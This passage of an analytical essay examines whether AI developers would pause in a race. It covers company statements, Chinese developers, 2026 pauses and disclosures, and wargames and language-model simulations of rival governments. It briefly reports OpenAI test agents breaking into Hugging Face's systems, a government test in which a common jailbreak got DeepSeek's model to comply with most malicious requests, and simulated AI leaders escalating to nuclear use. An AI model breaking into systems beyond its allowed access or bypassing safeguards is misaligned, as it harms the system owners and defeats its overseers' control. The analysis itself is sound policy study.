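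Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar case on additional grounds. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first reason depends on rivals. For the fourth premise he relies on what he calls a Race to the Top, in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure leads others to copy them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice.

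In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic pulls competitors into a race for superintelligence as well as a race for safety. Job candidates may also name a practice because they think Anthropic likes to hear it, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts people. He thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei allows and that the United States has other ways to manage the problem. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties, which would show how much of Amodei's case depends on what he expects others to do.

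Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) disputes the first premise, arguing that there is little evidence that China is racing for decisive superiority in AI. Lawfare's doubts about Washington's leverage over Chinese companies support the other side, because a leader with little leverage has fewer ways to stop a rival from exploiting a pause.

A small example shows how sure a developer needs to be that its rival would carry on before it decides against stopping. Suppose it puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent if both carry on, 25 per cent if it stops and its rival carries on, and 5 per cent if both stop. Let r be the chance that the rival carries on after the developer stops. Stopping then gives an average risk of 25r + 5(1 − r) per cent, which is above 20 per cent only if r is above 75 per cent. If the developer thinks a victory for its rival would be far worse, and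 raises the 25 per cent figure to 40, the threshold for r falls to about 43 per cent. A government that is frightened of its rival will therefore proceed on a much lower estimate of r than one that only thinks poorly of its rival's safety work.

Some companies also make statements that conflict with the first premise. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If both companies are sincere, each has at least one rival that would stop in some circumstances. Such statements are easy to make, however, and neither company has said exactly what evidence would make it stop.

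### Evidence about Chinese developers and officials

Chinese officials speak about the dangers of AI more often than the American argument suggests. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, vice-premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car whose driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. That April, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. In September 2025, a national standards body listed loss of human control as a risk in its safety framework.

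Chinese companies have made promises too. Zhipu signed safety commitments alongside American and European companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In December 2024 an industry alliance published commitments from 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a risk management framework. It separates "yellow lines", which are early warnings, from "red lines" that developers should not cross.

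The record of conduct is less reassuring. In September 2025 an American government testing centre reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The centre belongs to a government that competes with China, but DeepSeek's models are free to download, so others could check the results. The distillation campaigns, in which some companies forwarded customers' secrets to Anthropic, also suggest weak internal controls.

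Judging by their spending, Chinese companies seem to be racing with fewer resources. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest about $53 billion in AI and cloud computing over three years, while Amazon expected to spend about $100 billion on equipment and buildings in that year alone. But American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, so low spending may reflect limited supply and be a poor measure of how much they want to win. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and sets a target of 70 per cent adoption in key areas by 2027. However, the founder of DeepSeek has said his company's goal is human-level AI, and Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence.

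Treating "China" as one rival with one level of risk tolerance is therefore a mistake, an instance of the overestimate of central control that Jervis described. The evidence fits a group of fast followers that take fewer precautions than the American leaders, but it is weaker evidence that any of them would advance the frontier alone. This matters for the second premise because a follower depends partly on the leader. A laboratory that trains on Claude's answers has less to gain if Claude stops improving, so American restraint might slow it more than it would slow an independent competitor.

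The two governments have talked about AI since May 2024, when their officials met in Geneva. That November, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. During Xi's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his essay. The hotline doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI, but it could give each side evidence of the other's caution if they use it to report accidents they could have hidden.

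Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety and keep its restrictions on chip exports. An official in Beijing might accept the offer to coordinate as sincere and still see the export restrictions as proof that Washington means to stay ahead at China's expense. Patell and Guest described the same difficulty for a leading state that promises restraint. Export controls may slow Chinese developers while making their government more determined to catch up, and the available evidence doesn't show which effect is larger.

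### How rivals responded in 2026

Several developers announced incidents, pauses and new precautions in 2026, and these announcements give some evidence about how their rivals respond. In the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged incidents of their own, though Google did so only after a press report.

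A company that cares only about its reputation might disclose an incident after a rival does, so such a disclosure doesn't necessarily show growing caution. Suppose a laboratory has an unreported incident and would lose 60 if a journalist found it, but 30 if it disclosed the incident itself. To minimise its expected loss, it should disclose when the chance of discovery is above 50 per cent. If that chance is normally 30 per cent, it stays silent. A rival's announcement may raise the chance to 60 per cent, because reporters and officials begin looking for similar cases. The announcement may also make disclosure less damaging, because the laboratory is no longer alone. If the loss from disclosing falls to 15, the threshold drops to 25 per cent, which is below the normal chance of discovery. Either change is enough to make disclosure the better choice.

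In September Amodei published his first essay on slowing down. He announced that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like an employee's, and called on governments and the industry to control the pace of development. Within a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to adopt embedded evaluators too, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details were unfinished. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown.

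So one rival matched the step that was easiest to take and to define. Even that promise has since weakened. Mowshowitz reports that the laboratories have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access an employee would have, partly to protect intellectual property. An evaluator who sees only part of a company can't reliably assure rivals that the company is keeping to an agreed pace.

Larger sacrifices are harder to interpret. In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models while it improved their safety and security. It later said that this had a "real competitive cost", and that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards (NDTV Profit). On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve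 safety*). It also postponed its next system's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. It will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

Anthropic's delay came about two months after OpenAI's pause, but the timing doesn't show that the pause caused it. Amodei says the delay is needed to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match its developers' intentions), and that no particular incident prompted it. Anthropic could also afford the delay unusually well, having raised $81.3 billion in a share sale 11 days earlier, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic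 has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security and safety work, which is more persuasive than a statement because it uses scarce staff.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence and said that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI also promised to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although competitors could learn from the figures. According to race models, better information about OpenAI's position could calm rivals or provoke them, depending on how close they are. OpenAI argued that shared standards would keep more careful companies from losing out, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*.

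During the year, companies quickly copied each other's words and the precautions that required little sacrifice, but it is less clear that they copied any that required a lot. Amodei seems to have drawn a similar lesson, since UA.News quotes him saying that only law can ensure widespread compliance. Antitrust law could also discourage companies from coordinating a slowdown, and The Business Times noted that nobody knew whether American regulators would allow one.

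*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatures are evidence that many people inside rival companies would accept a slower pace if others did. However, the signatories chose to sign, so they may not represent their colleagues, and most do not make their employers' decisions.

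### How a forecast can make itself true

In the earlier example, a developer carries on if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above 75 per cent. Suppose both developers have the same figures. If each starts by putting the chance at 80 per cent, both carry on, as each expected of the other. If each starts at 40 per cent, both stop, which is also what each thought the other would probably do. The technology and the danger are the same in both cases, so the outcomes differ only because the developers' expectations do.

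The Allies' fear of a German bomb was mistaken, and it didn't lead Germany to build one because the German government didn't know about the Manhattan Project. AI developers, however, read each other's policies. When Anthropic states that it can't commit to stopping because others probably won't, OpenAI and DeepSeek learn that Anthropic is less likely to stop and have less reason to hold back themselves. A government strategy that describes AI as a race to be won has the same effect on foreign governments.

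While everyone is racing, an assessor cannot distinguish a correct forecast that a rival will race regardless from a self-fulfilling one. Suppose an assessor thinks a rival is equally likely to be determined or conditional. A determined rival carries on 90 per cent of the time whatever others do. A conditional rival carries on 90 per cent of the time if it expects others to, but only 30 per cent of the time if it expects them to stop. The assessor cannot learn which kind the rival is by seeing it carry on during a race, since both kinds do so equally often. If the rival carries on after a pause it believes is real, the chance that it is determined rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If it slows down, the chance falls to about 13 per cent.

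The useful evidence comes from occasions when a rival had good reason to expect restraint. The pauses of 2026 are poor tests because they were short, outsiders could not easily verify them, and a competitor that had already booked its computing power might have been unable to change its plans within six weeks. A longer delay, confirmed by embedded evaluators and accompanied by a public offer to extend it if others joined, would give clearer evidence. Internal records could also help. If a rival's leaders fixed their schedule before they learned of a competitor's plans, and kept to it after the competitor slowed down, the forecast that rivals will not slow down was probably right. If they sped up after reading that the other side would never stop, the forecast helped to cause the behaviour it predicted.

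If the rival turns out to be determined, the developer that paused for such a test will have given up part of its lead. This loss is smallest for a developer with a large lead, and Anthropic's policy already requires the company to wait when it has one. Close rivals would lose less ground with a pause that begins only when both sides have confirmed it, but that depends on inspections that neither companies nor governments have yet shown they will fully accept.

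## Simulating rivals with wargames and language models

A developer that pauses to see how a rival responds gives up part of its lead. In a few hours, a wargame can explore how the rival might respond. People play governments, companies or armed forces in an invented crisis, and an umpire decides the results of their choices. Researchers now also assign some of these roles to language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots.

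### What players can reveal

An article on War on the Rocks, a defence website, describes wargame data as fundamentally human. Players bring professional habits and attitudes to risk that might never come up in an interview. Because the reasons for their moves also matter, organisers ask players to explain them in a debrief. If the United States pauses its AI projects in a game, six groups playing China all respond by speeding up, and four later say they took the pause for a trick, the organisers have found a possible reaction and a reason for it. They can then consider how the United States might prove that a pause was genuine.

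The exercises have not shown how likely the reaction is. Girven, who works on RAND's exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that equals or surpasses people at a wide range of tasks), counts 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. That is about six runs per scenario. If none of the six ended in an attack on a rival, the chance of an attack could still be as high as 39 per cent, because at that rate six runs without an attack would happen about one time in twenty.

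Even that calculation assumes that players choose as real leaders would, but players have almost nothing to lose and must imagine the loss, L, that their government would suffer. This could push the result in either direction, because some people will gamble more freely when no one will die, while others will avoid anything that looks reckless in front of their colleagues.

In some exercises, nobody plays the rival. RAND's *Infinite Potential* covers seven "Societal Warfare" games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, with a scenario in which China ran an influence campaign and then attacked AI infrastructure. The players were all government policymakers responding to the campaign, and they struggled to work out who was responsible in time to act. The games therefore provide evidence about the defender, but not about whether China would do such a thing.

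### A race around a table

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which teams play the rivals. Some play the American and Chinese governments, and others play developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Each turn, a team chooses which research to fund and what other actions to take. It can keep some actions secret, so the other teams can't be sure how far ahead it is. Facilitators decide what happens as a result.

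Facilitators who oversaw 43 of these games over four years noticed that teams often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. They also noticed that cybersecurity mattered a great deal and that an unexpected crisis could quickly change the course of a game. In these games, good endings nearly always required coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

The exercise is meant to explore plausible futures and to make people aware of the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. A game built to raise awareness of those risks has to make racing dangerous, so citing its bad endings as evidence that racing is dangerous would be circular. The strain on agreements is more informative, because it came from the players' own choices. But the patterns come from facilitators' observations, and dramatic games are probably easier to remember than dull ones.

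A team can also play a rival only as boldly or cleverly as its members can imagine. In one session of the AI Futures tabletop game, the China team had to represent a competent government that would accept neither an AI catastrophe nor American dominance. One participant thought afterwards that the team could have been bolder and wanted to try again, pressing for a deal much earlier. The session was evidence about the particular people playing China. If they come from the same circle of Western officials and researchers as the America team, the game can reproduce mirror-imaging, and more sessions with similar players won't remove it.

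### Breakwater

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about whether either country would attack the other's AI projects to slow them down, by hacking, military force or other means. RAND designed it to explore when competitors would take such preventive action, what stabilises or destabilises the competition, and how beliefs about the course and timing of AI development affect strategy and risk tolerance. RAND describes the results so far as initial observations and hypotheses, which is appropriate because they come from only a handful of early plays.

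An invented example shows how a player's belief about timing could affect their choice. Suppose losing the race is a loss of 100, attacking the rival is a loss of 20, and a player who waits has a 50 per cent chance of losing the race, for an average loss of 50. One player expects AGI within two years and thinks an attack would delay the rival past the decisive moment, cutting the chance of losing the race to 20 per cent. His average loss from attacking is 20 + 20 = 40, so he attacks. Another player expects AGI in ten years and thinks the rival would make up most of the delay, so an attack would cut the chance only to 45 per cent. Her average loss from attacking is 45 + 20 = 65, so she waits.

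The two players fear defeat and war equally, but an observer would call the first one bolder. To separate beliefs from risk tolerance, the organisers would have to ask each player for a timeline before the game and compare players who gave the same answer.

A different RAND scenario, in which participants advised a simulated American national security adviser, provides some evidence that beliefs matter. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage urged a more aggressive response. The belief may have caused the aggression, or hawkish people may be more likely to hold it. Assigning beliefs to players at random would help distinguish these explanations. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, crisis games in early 2023 came closer to that design by varying what experienced national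 security players knew about a rival's AI.

RAND researchers David Frelinger and Karl Mueller worry about the same beliefs outside the wargame. In the RAND podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger says the competition leaves many openings for misunderstanding and "self-induced fears" because it is about expectations for the future. A government that expects AGI in ten years may see no reason for anyone to attack its data centres, and so misjudge a rival that expects AGI in two.

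### A language model as the adversary

In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues describe open-ended wargames as games in which players state their moves in ordinary language and adjudicators propose the outcomes. Language models can do either job, and they are cheap enough for an assessor to run one crisis a thousand times, which seems to solve the problem of having only six runs.

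Averaging many simulation runs doesn't remove a mistake they all share. When the errors of n runs have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as informative as n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent runs. With 1,000 runs and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Copies of one model given the same prompt are likely to share many of their errors.

In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the National Security Institute at George Mason University reports on a NATO exercise in which it used an AI-powered player as the adversary. The scenario began when a Russian drilling platform, escorted by warships, anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. NATO's players had to decide whether the platform was civilian, commercial or a military encroachment. The game lasted five turns, representing about 24 hours, and the organisers gave both the human players and the AI incomplete information.

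Limiting what the AI knows is sensible, since a real adversary doesn't know everything either. But a game can only show what might follow from a rival's beliefs, not what those beliefs are, so the organisers had to decide what the simulated Moscow believed. Sherman Kent's analysts misjudged the real Moscow's beliefs in 1962.

*Red Kraken*, a CSIS report on a cyber exercise, goes further, saying that the game showed how effective a trained agent can be at "mimicking Beijing" and suggesting that others be built for Tehran, Moscow, Pyongyang and non-state groups. The players found the agent convincing, but that is weak evidence that Beijing would act as the agent did. A language model may fail in the same way as the former communists in Kent's story, because it learns largely from published writing, which includes official statements and foreigners' opinions about China but very little of what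 Chinese leaders say in private.

### Models in an AI race game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put language models into the race game that Fernández Domingos and Han had used to study how people behave when they fall behind. Fernández Domingos and Han also took part in the new study. The rules for two players are unchanged. If both choose Safe, each earns 1 for the round, and if both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. A player who chooses Unsafe against a Safe rival earns 2.4 and leaves the rival with 0.6. Unsafe therefore always earns more within a round, before counting the risk of a final setback.

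The table shows each player's average payoff when both follow the same fixed rule. The last column shows the most common strategy in a model of evolving populations, which the researchers used as a theoretical benchmark.

| Maximum chance of a setback | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Commonest strategy in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | Always Unsafe |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | Start Unsafe, then copy the rival |
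| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | Start Safe, then copy the rival |

Before interpreting any moves, Pham and colleagues checked whether the models could follow the game by asking them 41 short questions about the rules, the current position and the payoffs. For example, a player who has chosen Unsafe twice in five rounds has moved six steps and, where the maximum chance of a setback is 60 per cent, faces a 24 per cent chance of one if it wins at that point. Models could recite the rules well and still struggle to track the position and calculate average payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic could change their later choices.

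A model that underestimates its chance of a setback will choose Unsafe and appear risk-tolerant, just as a misinformed actor does in the decision rule. Its moves alone don't show whether it tolerates risk or has misjudged the odds, so a simulation that doesn't check the model's estimates could make a rival seem reckless because of an arithmetic error.

The researchers tested seven model versions and found no common strategy. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play could respond differently to risk, to the rival's last move and to being ahead or behind. The models played more extreme policies than the people in the earlier experiment and showed less variety.

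The overall rate is misleading because it can hide differences between models. If one model always chooses Unsafe and another always chooses Safe, together they choose Unsafe half the time. That might exactly match the rate for a group of people, even though no one in the group plays like either model. An assessor who used the first model to simulate a competitor would conclude that the competitor never slows down, while using the second would lead to the opposite conclusion. Repeating the runs would not reveal any doubt, because each model always makes the same choice.

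Pham and colleagues also gave some models a persona, a sentence describing the executive in charge. One set of personas had six levels of risk tolerance, based on a standard test that uses gambles. In another, the executive believed either that companies do better through mutual restraint or that one gains only at another's expense. In races between three, four or five companies, the link between a company's position and its Unsafe play varied with both the model and the persona. The risk personas are a doubtful way to represent a particular rival, because people's choices among gambles hadn't predicted how they played the race.

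Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily as companies were added. This is hard to interpret because all the companies split a fixed benefit each round. When every company chooses Safe, each one's payoff per round is 1 with two companies, 0 with four and -0.2 with five. Pham and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the effect of an extra company, and they limit all their findings to the models, prompts and settings they tested.

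### Simulated nuclear crises

In 2024, in an early study of how language models behave in military crises, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had one model control all eight imaginary countries in each simulation. All five models they tested escalated in some form, often unpredictably, and in rare cases the models used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, and using the same model for every country is a poor way to simulate relations between rivals.

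Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a more elaborate simulation in 2026. He set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another as the leaders of nuclear powers. In 95 per cent of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance, and no model ever gave way, although some reduced the level of violence.

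After reading this research, League and Dawson expected similar behaviour but did not find it at first (*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, War on the Rocks, 2026). They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. In the first run, the players made nuclear demonstrations but did not go to war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again found ways to avoid war, this time without demonstrations. The players had set their own agendas in both runs, but in the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

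Two peaceful runs are too few to contradict the 21 games, but they suggest that the games' design may have influenced Payne's results. A leader who can choose his aims may decide that a border is not worth a war, but one told to win it may treat compromise as failure. If organisers instruct a simulated China to prevent American dominance whatever the consequences and it then attacks, they learn little about China's risk tolerance, because they specified most of it themselves. League and Dawson want researchers to calibrate AI players before relying on them.

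### Comparisons with people

Researchers have begun to compare simulated players with human ones. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts', but the models could be more aggressive. Their choices also depended on which model was used and on whether it decided for a team directly or first wrote out a discussion among the team's members. These discussions were implausibly harmonious. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices, which is a serious defect in a tool for representing rivals with different risk tolerances.

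Other tests reviewed by Pham and colleagues support the same conclusion. In one project, models reproduced the general findings of three out of four experiments on people, but in the fourth their answers were more accurate than people's. Simulated markets have reproduced the broad differences between experimental conditions, though with less variety in strategy than among real participants. In simple cooperation games, reversing the order of the options in the prompt has changed how often models choose each one. An assessor could test how much this affects a particular forecast by rewording and reordering the prompt twenty times, and discard any conclusion that doesn't hold across the versions.

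All these comparisons use people in experiments as the standard. The participants in the race game were playing for small sums, and the experts in the crisis game knew that nobody would die, so a model that matched either group perfectly would still differ from real decision-makers in the same ways the group does. None of the comparisons checks a simulated government or company against what the real one later did.

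Historical cases are a flawed test of simulated rivals because models' training data includes the outcomes. A model playing Khrushchev in 1962 may withdraw the missiles because its training data records that he did. Events after the end of a model's training data avoid this problem. For example, a researcher could take a model with no information from after February 2026, describe Anthropic's accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and have it play each company for the next six months. At least two of the three were still collecting Claude's answers in July. A forecaster who assumed that exposed actors usually carry on would have got both right without a simulation, so a simulated rival would have to outperform that assumption over many cases to be worth consulting.
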